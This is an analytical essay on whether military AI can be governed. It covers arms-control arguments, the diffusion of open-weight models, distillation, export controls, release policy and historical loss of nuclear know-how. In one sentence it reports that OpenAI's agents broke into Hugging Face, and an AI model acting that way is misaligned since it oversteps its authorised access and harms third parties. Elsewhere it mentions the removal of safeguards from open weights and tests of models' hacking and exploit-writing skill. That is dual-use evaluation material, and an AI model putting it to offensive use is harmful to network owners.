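# Can AI be governed once it is part of a state's military strategy?

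## What it means to say that military AI cannot be undone

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. It ranges from software that sorts intelligence reports and plans supplies to weapons that find and strike targets by themselves, and several armies already fight with it. Many strategists think that once AI is part of a state's strategic posture (the forces, plans, doctrine and declared intentions with which it prepares to deter or fight), neither a treaty nor a change of mind will remove it. Other analysts think states can still limit particular uses of AI, as they have limited particular weapons in the past.

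Much policy depends on who is right. If neither reversal nor restraint is possible, diplomats who work for limits are wasting their time, and governments would do better to arm and prepare for accidents. If some limits can hold, it matters which ones and how soon states adopt them.

### Three versions of the claim

In *AI Weapons Are Here to Stay* (2018), Adam Wunische, a US Army veteran and then a doctoral student at Boston College, argued that states will use any weapon that works. He compared poison gas and the submarine, which arrived at about the same time and which many people found equally dishonourable. Delegates at the Hague conference of 1899 (Wunische puts it in Geneva in 1898) called for a ban on gas, and the London Protocol of 1936 sought to limit unrestricted submarine warfare, but only gas became taboo. Wunische argued that this was because the submarine was an effective weapon,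 while gas was hard to concentrate, hard to aim and liable to blow back on the side that released it. He expected AI to be effective too, since it helps with supply, training and intelligence as well as combat. He concluded that debate about the ethics of AI weapons is worth having but is unlikely to produce a taboo against them.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the verdict on gas is disputable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Lamberth and Scharre point out that the threat of gas alone makes enemy troops fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim. They argue that far more states would use gas if military value were all that counted.

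Hal Brands, a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, made a narrower claim in April 2023. He called great-power efforts to constrain military AI "almost certain to fail", for reasons drawn from the Cold War. Arms control works best when each side can see whether the other complies, as Washington and Moscow could when they observed each other's missile silos by satellite, but most military AI can't be seen from space. It also works best among few parties, whereas dozens of countries now explore military AI and private firms do most of the research. Rivals find arms control attractive when they no longer expect to pull ahead, and Washington and Beijing both still hope to. It also tends to come with a general easing of tension, of which Brands saw no sign. These last two conditions can change, and Brands allows that the two governments may someday decide that cooperation is the smaller risk. His conclusion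 is therefore a forecast about the coming years, not a claim that anything is irreversible.

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, goes furthest. Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and policy analyst, says the components of AI weapons (3D printing, drone designs, explosives, graphics chips, freely available models) have already spread, are fairly easy to hide, and could not be fully controlled even if the major powers agreed to try. He thinks it is "nearly impossible" to verify reliably that states are keeping an agreement, because governments can conceal or falsify software and training data. Inspections would also give each side a chance to spy on the other's most guarded systems. He concludes that broad arms control between the United States and China is highly unlikely and a global regime less likely still, but that the two could cooperate on narrow matters,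 such as preventing an AI model from starting a war by accident. Ferguson discloses holdings in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, so he stands to gain if governments keep buying AI.

Ferguson and Wunische both base their arguments on AI's military value, which the 2026 war with Iran has made harder to judge. Ferguson thinks that the United States lost because it had too few AI-enabled drones. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes instead that strategic air power failed again, even with AI's help. A failed air campaign means that the claim that AI works needs evidence for each use, though it does not prove the software useless.

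Critics of autonomous weapons often believe the weapons will spread. Daan Kayser, who led a report on them for the peace organisation PAX, told the news site Axios, in *Avoiding the AI weapons race*, that they will proliferate widely once anyone develops them, and that others will then use them against their makers. For a critic, that is a reason to stop them early. Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, thought the race was well under way and concluded that states should manage it. The scholarly article *Banning Autonomous Weapons* disputes another inference, that because the weapons are coming anyway, lawyers must find a justification for them or governments will ignore the law. People who agree that the technology will spread therefore recommend quite different responses, which suggests that their recommendations depend mostly on other premises.

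### Four claims in one image

Someone who says that the genie is out of the bottle may mean that engineers cannot unlearn what they know, such as how to train a system that recognises tanks in drone footage.

Or the speaker may mean that nobody can recall the copies of a model. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights. When a developer lets anyone download that file, the model is called open-weight, and copies are soon on machines in many countries.

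A stronger claim is that armed forces cannot stop using AI. It may be too valuable to give up, or their plans, routines and staffing may have come to depend on it, which is called embedding. Withdrawal means ending a use, which takes more than changing suppliers. If another company's model takes over the work, the US Department of Defense's removal of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 is only a substitution.

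Finally, the speaker may mean that states cannot agree on limits, or cannot keep the limits they agree on.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. An army can delete a program while copies of it remain all over the world, and it can end a practice that all its engineers know how to restart. A limit on a weapon can also hold even if the knowledge of how to build it is permanent. Engineers know how to build lasers that permanently blind people, and no government has tried to suppress that knowledge. States nevertheless agreed to prohibit such lasers, and Lamberth and Scharre judged in 2022 that the ban had worked remarkably well. The ban has no formal inspection system, and it still allows armies to use "dazzlers", lasers that blind a person only temporarily.

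The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can limit a weapon even though they cannot unlearn how to make it, but not that an army will give up something it already needs. States banned these lasers before armies had come to rely on them, and they gave up little, since a dazzler does much the same job. In the title of a 2015 article, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof called the ban a "poor precedent" for a ban on autonomous weapons.

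### The argument in premises

None of the three authors sets out the whole argument, but their pieces, with one addition about dependence, fit together as follows.

1. Knowledge of how to build military AI, once gained, does not disappear.
2. Nobody can recall the models, designs and chips that have already spread.
3. Armed forces that adopt AI come to depend on it, and removing it would cost them more than they are willing to pay.
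4. No state will give up military AI while a rival might keep it.
5. No state can reliably check whether a rival has kept a promise to give up military AI or to limit it.
6. Therefore, once AI is part of strategic posture, states will neither end its military use nor hold to agreed limits on it.

The premises about knowledge and copies establish only that the capability stays within reach. This is a difficulty for any treaty because it makes breakout possible, meaning that a state could quickly return to the forbidden capability, ideally before others can respond. But states leave many capabilities within reach unused. To show that states will never stop using military AI, the argument also needs the premises that they depend on it, fear being the first to give it up, and cannot verify that others have done so.

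Brands and Ferguson both argue for the last two. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) also finds the fear of going first in Washington and Beijing. Each worries that restraint would give the other an advantage, although officials from both returned to talks on AI in May 2026. The premise about dependence gets much less support. Wunische argues that AI is useful, but a useful thing can still be easy to remove. Lamberth and Scharre, who are on the other side of the debate, state the premise better. They say that bans are in one respect easier for new technologies, because states are not yet giving up a weapon that their security depends on and that has advocates inside the bureaucracy.

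The conclusion also goes further than the premises support. If all five premises hold for giving up military AI as a whole, then states will not give it up as a whole, but they may still accept some limits unless the premises also hold for each limit separately. A government that is afraid to renounce AI may be willing to renounce one use of it, and inspectors who cannot read a rival's software may still be able to count its drones. Ferguson objects that the treaties he discusses require universal compliance, but many possible agreements do not.

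### What military AI covers

How hard military AI is to undo therefore depends largely on the kind. The least dramatic kind is software for analysis and planning, which predicts engine failures, sorts images and routes supplies. Lamberth and Scharre expect many military applications to be of this kind. An army could in principle return this work to its staff one office at a time. But a treaty banning such software would have almost no chance of working, because the programs look like those of any large company and rivals could not tell whether they were still running.

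Targeting support software proposes what to strike and leaves the decision to a person. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* describes several Israeli systems, among them Habsora and Lavender, which reportedly raised analysts' output from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, doubts the value of that decision when people put too much trust in a machine's recommendation. Armies chose targets long before they had such software, so they could still do so without it, but more slowly. A force whose war plan assumes 100 new targets a day would then need a different plan.

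In cyber operations, AI finds weaknesses in computer networks, for defence or attack. Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, expected AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous here, because software is not slowed by the logistics of physical war. There is no hardware to scrap or photograph, so a limit would probably have to cover what states attack rather than what they own.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, draw most of the public attention. Russell (2022), writing as an opponent, stressed that they were already in use and that more than a dozen nations were working on highly capable versions. Not all of them need AI in the current sense, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) singles out for regulation those that use AI for targeting or battlefield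 decisions. A state can at least destroy the physical weapon or decline to build it, but the autonomy lies in the software, and a state that removed it could restore it with an update.

The remaining kind is support to nuclear command, which includes early warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to report the alert as a confirmed strike. That system was far simpler than today's AI, but the worry about automation is the same, because commanders want nuclear weapons always to work when authorised and never otherwise. Few states have nuclear weapons, so few would need to agree to keep AI out of launch decisions. But Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably could not observe whether such a restriction was in force.

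The kinds may therefore differ in how reversible they are and why. Diplomatic efforts also do not match the danger very closely. Geist pointed out in 2016 that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select targets at all, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover them.

### Kinds of arms control, and the case for partial limits

Arms control covers agreed or tacit limits between states on developing, making, deploying or using weapons. Lamberth and Scharre sort these limits by the stage at which they apply. Non-proliferation tries to stop the underlying technology from spreading, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. A ban forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile a weapon but doesn't restrict the underlying technology, as with landmines. Numerical limits allow a weapon but cap how many a state may hold in peacetime. Rules of use govern what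 armed forces may do with a weapon in war, and may forbid its use altogether.

Lamberth and Scharre, who take the opposing position, concede that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, since AI is more like electricity than like a submarine. Such a ban would lack the clarity of "no gas", a rule that every soldier understands. It would be like a promise in the late nineteenth century to fight without industry, when nobody could have said where the line ran between a factory and a weapon. Yet states of that period did try to restrain particular products of industry, including exploding bullets, gas and submarines, and some of those attempts succeeded. Lamberth and Scharre think that states could do the same for specific uses of AI.

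Governments have begun to divide over how to regulate autonomous weapons. According to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, the United States and Russia think existing law is sufficient, while Serbia and Kiribati want a total ban. A growing group that includes Germany and the Netherlands would outlaw some applications and strictly regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

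Some proposals are less restrictive than a limit. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, the processing power used to train a model. Both could keep building models but would be less able to surprise each other. Daley assumes that both sides want such warning, and acknowledges that verification cannot create a shared interest where there is none. A state that expects a decisive lead has little reason to sign such an agreement.

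Lamberth and Scharre, who favor partial limits, also use the image of the genie out of the bottle to warn that some applications may prove hard to control once armed forces have integrated them or used them in battle. Scharre wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2024, after a Ukrainian company had deployed an autonomous drone, that a wholesale ban may be unrealistic. He added that governments could still adopt many practical regulations, but that the time to do so was running out fast.

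## How AI capability spreads and why copies cannot be recalled

The time governments have to agree on limits depends partly on diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to other states and groups. AI can spread as a finished model, as a stolen copy, as an imitation trained on another model's answers, or as know-how in published papers. It also spreads without any transfer, because training gets cheaper each year and more developers can afford to build the same capability themselves.

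### Why nobody can roll back a release

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the finished product without paying for its development, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can download that in three and a half hours.

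The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review advised by nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how little a developer can do once a model's files are public. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the files, which stops many casual users, but a determined user can still find copies that people have stored on their own machines or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The developer of a closed model can fix or withdraw it for everybody at once, because users reach it only through the developer's servers.

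The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes the same point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its built-in safeguards. AISI also counts this permanence as a benefit, since nobody else can change or discontinue a model that users hold themselves. That would appeal to an army, because a supplier can cut off access to a closed model in the middle of a war but cannot cut off a copy on the army's own computers.

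The copies do not improve by themselves, so holders who want to keep up with the frontier (the most capable models of the day) need either the next release or the means to train a better model. Developers can decide not to publish, and some already publish less. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, whose findings appear in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, Meta moved from open models to a closed one, Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, and developers now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights. Nobody can recall the models already released, but how much more spreads depends partly on what developers choose to publish.

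### Theft, imitation and published methods

Stealing a closed model's weights gives the thief a copy of the model, just as downloading an open model does, but the closed model is usually more capable. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but this is weak reassurance because a state that had succeeded would want to keep it secret. They cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to keep out the best-resourced attackers, and they expect some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, to take years. The owner of a stolen model can no more recall it than a developer can recall a model it has published, and may not even know that a copy exists.

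Distillation transfers less than copying a model's weights does. A developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a second model to imitate them, so the second model gains some of the first one's skills. The strong model's owner can close the accounts it catches, which makes further copying harder, but it cannot remove anything from an imitation that already exists. In late July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models illicitly. It hinted at sanctions and a ban on American firms using Chinese models. By the end of that week, @IT reports, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Developers who object to distillation complain that it breaks their terms of service, not that it breaches copyright, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright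 covers weights.

Imitation may also copy some skills better than others. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. They found it ahead of an earlier open-weight leader, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, but far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason, but this remains a guess because testing K3's skills cannot show how it learned them.

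Readers of a published method learn how to build a model, but they still have to find the chips, data and engineers. Developers can stop publishing, but nobody can make readers forget what is already published. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes how quickly open models have followed closed ones. Open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open one four months later, though it did not fully catch up. These intervals reflect published methods, imitation and independent work, and nobody has separated their effects.

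Knowledge of how to build a model spreads more slowly than the model itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in 2026, and that none came with the training data information required by the usual definition of open source. An army with the weights can run and adapt the model but may be unable to build its successor, especially if that also takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing.

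### Cheaper training

Suppose that a developer needs C(0) operations of compute today to train a model with a given capability. If better algorithms and data cut that requirement by a factor of g every year, then after t years the same capability takes

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Researchers disagree widely about g. The table starts from a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The last column gives the time until the same capability takes fewer than 10^25, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

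| Yearly factor g | Compute needed after two years | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 25 months |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 15 months |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10^23 | about 10 months |

After two years, the requirement is 28 times smaller at the fastest rate than at the slowest. If g is 16, any agreement that monitors large training runs would have to keep lowering its threshold, or it would soon fail to cover the capability it was meant to cover.

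Estimates of g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, differ partly because they compare different models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes estimates of training compute beside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and scored 126 in March 2023. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, less than a third as many, and scored 148. Because Kimi K2.5 scored well above GPT-4, this comparison gives only a minimum for g, of about 1.6. Comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 gives a much higher figure. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 after an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, and Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute. If that pace held for a year, g would be well over 100.

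Neither figure is a good estimate of g. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 "speculative", and OpenAI may have used more compute than the result required. If Moonshot trained on the answers of stronger models, some of its saving came from other companies' spending, and a developer with no stronger model to copy could not repeat it. Analysts also measure different things. Some measure how much training methods have improved with data and tests held fixed, while others look for the cheapest model that reaches an old score, which tends to give a higher number. Reasoning models make g harder still to estimate because they shift some of the computation from training to use.

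Governments cannot reverse this trend, because it comes from thousands of separate improvements that many developers share. Governments can only limit the hardware used to train AI.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the easiest part of AI's spread to measure. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the Capabilities Index was 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, but the difference is too small to show a trend. The index is also imprecise. Its range for Kimi K2.6, for example, is 148 to 159, which is wider than the whole gap.

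AISI measured hacking skills directly by giving each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and finding the earlier closed model with a similar success rate. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack alone on simulated company networks without active defenders. On one such attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

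AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. CAISI separately judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Those closed models had improved sharply in April, and AISI warns that its figures are not a forecast of how soon open-weight developers will match that improvement.

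Later measurements fall in a similar range. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September 2026 from the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on a newer Epoch AI index of hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

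The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Its lag was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer. A military customer with access to such a model would have a larger lead than these figures show.

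None of these tests measures performance on a military task. A model's ability to recognise tanks in drone footage depends more on training pictures of tanks than on skill at mathematics, and a general index gives little information about who has those pictures. For tasks that general models can do, such as writing or running hacking tools and summarising intelligence, a lag of three to seven months is short compared with the years armed forces usually take to adopt new equipment.

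### What still slows diffusion

A model file is easy to copy, but running a large model takes scarce hardware. Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more AI chips, and according to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have it can't run it. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. A military that can download the strongest open model may therefore have to use a much weaker one, especially on a drone or in a vehicle.

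This obstacle shrinks over time for any fixed level of capability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But the savings came mostly in running models that were already trained, and training an advanced model remains out of reach for most countries. Gomes also cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the chips that AI needs. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

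Unlike weights, chips have a supply that a government can interrupt, because someone has to make, ship, power and eventually replace each one. The argument for irreversibility leaves this out. The United States interrupts the supply with export controls, which forbid the sale of certain chips to certain buyers without a licence, but smugglers get round them. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. DeepSeek also built its R1 reasoning model despite the controls, which Gomes takes as proof that controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models from appearing.

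Controls can still slow a rival without stopping it. They limit how many models a state can train and how many copies it can run at once more than they limit any single training run. A military that wants AI to read every intercepted message needs far more chips than one that wants to test a prototype. The effect also grows over time, because the world's new computing capacity doubles about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so a fixed stock of smuggled chips soon becomes a small share of the total. China's 10 percent share is consistent with effective controls but does not prove that they work, because investment and demand also affect it.

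Gomes objects more broadly that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and models that nobody monitors, so governments see less of how AI is used without reducing the risk in proportion. His argument depends on how many buyers gave up instead of evading the rules, and the smuggling case shows only that some evaded them.

Developers who withhold their best models apply the remaining brake, and it is not obvious whom that brake slows.

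### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, July 2026) presents a mathematical model of a developer's choice about releasing an AI system. The developer can keep the system on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. Commey ranks these policies by their benefits to society minus their harms.

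Three groups respond to the choice. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal model weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Opportunists misuse AI only when access is easy. Defenders are the many scattered people and organisations that protect computer systems, often with little money.

Commey assumes that if the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random delay. Each group has a constant rate λ of finding one, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Whenever the adversaries' rate is higher, withholding gives them more time with the capability, on average, than it gives defenders.

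The next step is to ask what publication would add. By time t a group has already found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt), so publication raises its expected capability by

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. With the baseline rates, publication adds 39 percent of q for adversaries after one year and 50 percent for defenders. Defenders gain more because more of them would still have been waiting. Opportunists, who have almost no other route, gain nearly the full 100 percent.

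These numbers alone do not show that publication is the better policy. Suppose that q is the same for everyone and that a unit of capability does as much harm in the hands of an adversary or an opportunist as it does good in a defender's. Publication then adds 0.50 of benefit and 1.39 of harm, before accounting for the fact that nobody can take the model back. Commey says that neither result makes publication preferable, and he finds that each of the four policies is best under some set of assumptions.

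Commey's waiting times are also assumptions, and the measured lags are shorter. With an average wait of four months, λ would equal 3, and publication would add only about 5 percent to either group's capability after a year. More seriously, he treats the two groups' delays as independent. In practice, an important substitute for a closed model is another developer's open-weight release, which reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. While some developers keep publishing, one company's decision to withhold its model delays both groups by similar amounts. The asymmetry Commey describes would matter more if every leading developer withheld its models, because defenders would have no open release to use, while adversaries could still steal or distil the closed models.

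One incident supports his concern for defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company turned to closed frontier models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests. It then used an open-weight model, which The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies as GLM-5.2. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies in the same article that attackers move faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Epoch AI has since found evidence for his view. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

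Speed matters even more for a head start, which helps only if defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If the developer publishes after six months and adversaries find substitutes at Commey's rate, defenders who need six months on average to put protection in place succeed about 52 percent of the time, assuming their time varies randomly in the same way. If they need a year on average, the figure drops to 32 percent. AISI describes the current lag as a period for this kind of preparation, so its value depends on how quickly hospitals, utilities and armies can repair their systems.

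Withholding a model is a weak form of arms control between rival great powers, because the other side's military can steal it, imitate it or build a substitute. Withholding does more to delay armed groups and poorer states, which rely on what others publish and have few chips of their own.

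## Whether the ability to build and use a weapon can be lost

The argument for irreversibility starts from the premise that knowledge of how to build military AI, once gained, does not disappear. People have said the same of nuclear weapons since 1945. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that this is only partly true, because the world would lose some of its ability to make nuclear weapons if it stopped designing and making them for long enough.

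### The case that states could "uninvent" the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi contrast explicit knowledge with tacit, or hands-on, knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. Written knowledge can outlast the person who recorded it, but a skill is lost if the last person who has it dies without teaching anyone else. Others must then work it out again, which may be no easier than the first time.

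Part of their evidence is the history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In the version of the article reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they show how badly the laboratory's founders underestimated the work involved. Physicists understood the principle of the bomb by early 1943, and some thought the rest would be easy. The first plans, in the autumn of 1942, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, largely because engineering jobs that had looked routine turned out to be hard.

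MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, puts the number of fully experienced American designers at a few dozen at most, and falling.

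The most striking evidence comes from countries that tried to repeat the American bomb programme. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project, and the British design differed significantly from the original. But the loss of tacit knowledge was not the only cause of these delays. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions.

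MacKenzie and Spinardi say their evidence is strong but not conclusive. They conclude that after a pause of perhaps two generations, states could still make nuclear weapons but would have to reinvent much of the process, which is a narrower claim than the word "uninvention" suggests. They also caution against overstating the difficulty, because later builders know from earlier programmes roughly how hard the task is, civilian nuclear power and other military work preserve some of the skills, and a crude weapon might be simpler to make. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that the erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. He says a state must also dismantle the institutions and materials that sustain its weapons and change what the weapons mean to people.

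### Fogbank

The United States has already accidentally lost the ability to make a material used in one of its nuclear weapons. The material, Fogbank, is part of the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, closed the plant in the 1990s and then dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the NNSA no longer knew how to make the material because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff with the expertise had retired or left.

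The NNSA anticipated the problem. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and to develop an easier substitute. But it dropped the substitute at the start, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. The new plant opened about a year late, and the NNSA stopped paying for the pilot work in 2003, though it resumed some of it a year later. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. It spent $69 million as a result: $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant on standby.

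The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, read the GAO's report as a story of mismanagement rather than missing expertise. The report partly supports this reading, since the GAO thought better management might have avoided the delay. But the GAO also said plainly that the NNSA had lost the knowledge. In answers on the Center's website, the NNSA admitted that retirements had complicated the work and added that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

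The loss was real, but the United States could afford to repair it. The $69 million, which excluded the new plant, was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that the NNSA then expected the whole W76 programme to cost. The first refurbished warhead came about eight years after the programme began and two and a half years after the plant opened. The NNSA also had working weapons laboratories throughout, which a state returning to nuclear weapons after two generations would not have.

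### The Nth Country Experiment

An American experiment of the 1960s suggests that some of the knowledge is easier to recover. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory tested whether a small state could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. In spring 1964 it gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. They could use only open literature and unclassified help, including the laboratory's computers. They could consult their supervising committee only in writing, because its members' facial expressions might have revealed whether the physicists were on the right track.

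The work took about three years instead of the planned one. At the end, James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the project's report, told them their weapon would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

Nobody built the design, however. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), a post on a nuclear history blog, points out that designing a weapon on paper is trivial compared with producing the material, shaping the parts and assembling them without getting killed. The physicists were also in the top quarter of American PhDs in their field, and Frank doubted that any three could have done it. People who had spent their careers on such weapons told them the design would work, but a new nuclear state would have no such experts to ask. The physicists thought their design was credible without a test, but a government staking its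 security on it might want more assurance.

The experiment weakens MacKenzie and Spinardi's case about crude first designs, an exception they had left open, but does little to weaken their case about production. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in a CIA journal, lists what a state needs to join the nuclear powers. The list includes physicists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A few clever people with a library can replace the designers, at least for a crude weapon, but they can't replace the other things on the list.

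### Building a weapon and fighting with it

A state that has a weapon may still be unable to fight well with it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz built his adoption-capacity theory on this point in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. The cost is lower if the technology also has a civilian market. Reorganisation is harder for a force that has a fixed idea of its main task and rarely experiments.

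Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organizational change, so few navies have mastered them. Britain pioneered the carrier, but the American and Japanese navies overtook it before the Second World War. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits and fights. Horowitz found that older militant groups with settled methods were slower to adopt it.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), explain why even copying a weapon has become slow. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new Dreadnought battleship within a few years, using industrial skills it already had. China had far more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite its large industry and cyber espionage. They argue that modern weapons have so many interacting parts that much of the know-how lies in the organisations that have spent years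 finding and fixing faults. Stealing the drawings does not provide that experience. Their main comparison uses two cases a century apart, and a rival can be dangerous without equalling the best American fighter. Still, their account fits the Soviet and British experience with the bomb.

### What travels with a weights file

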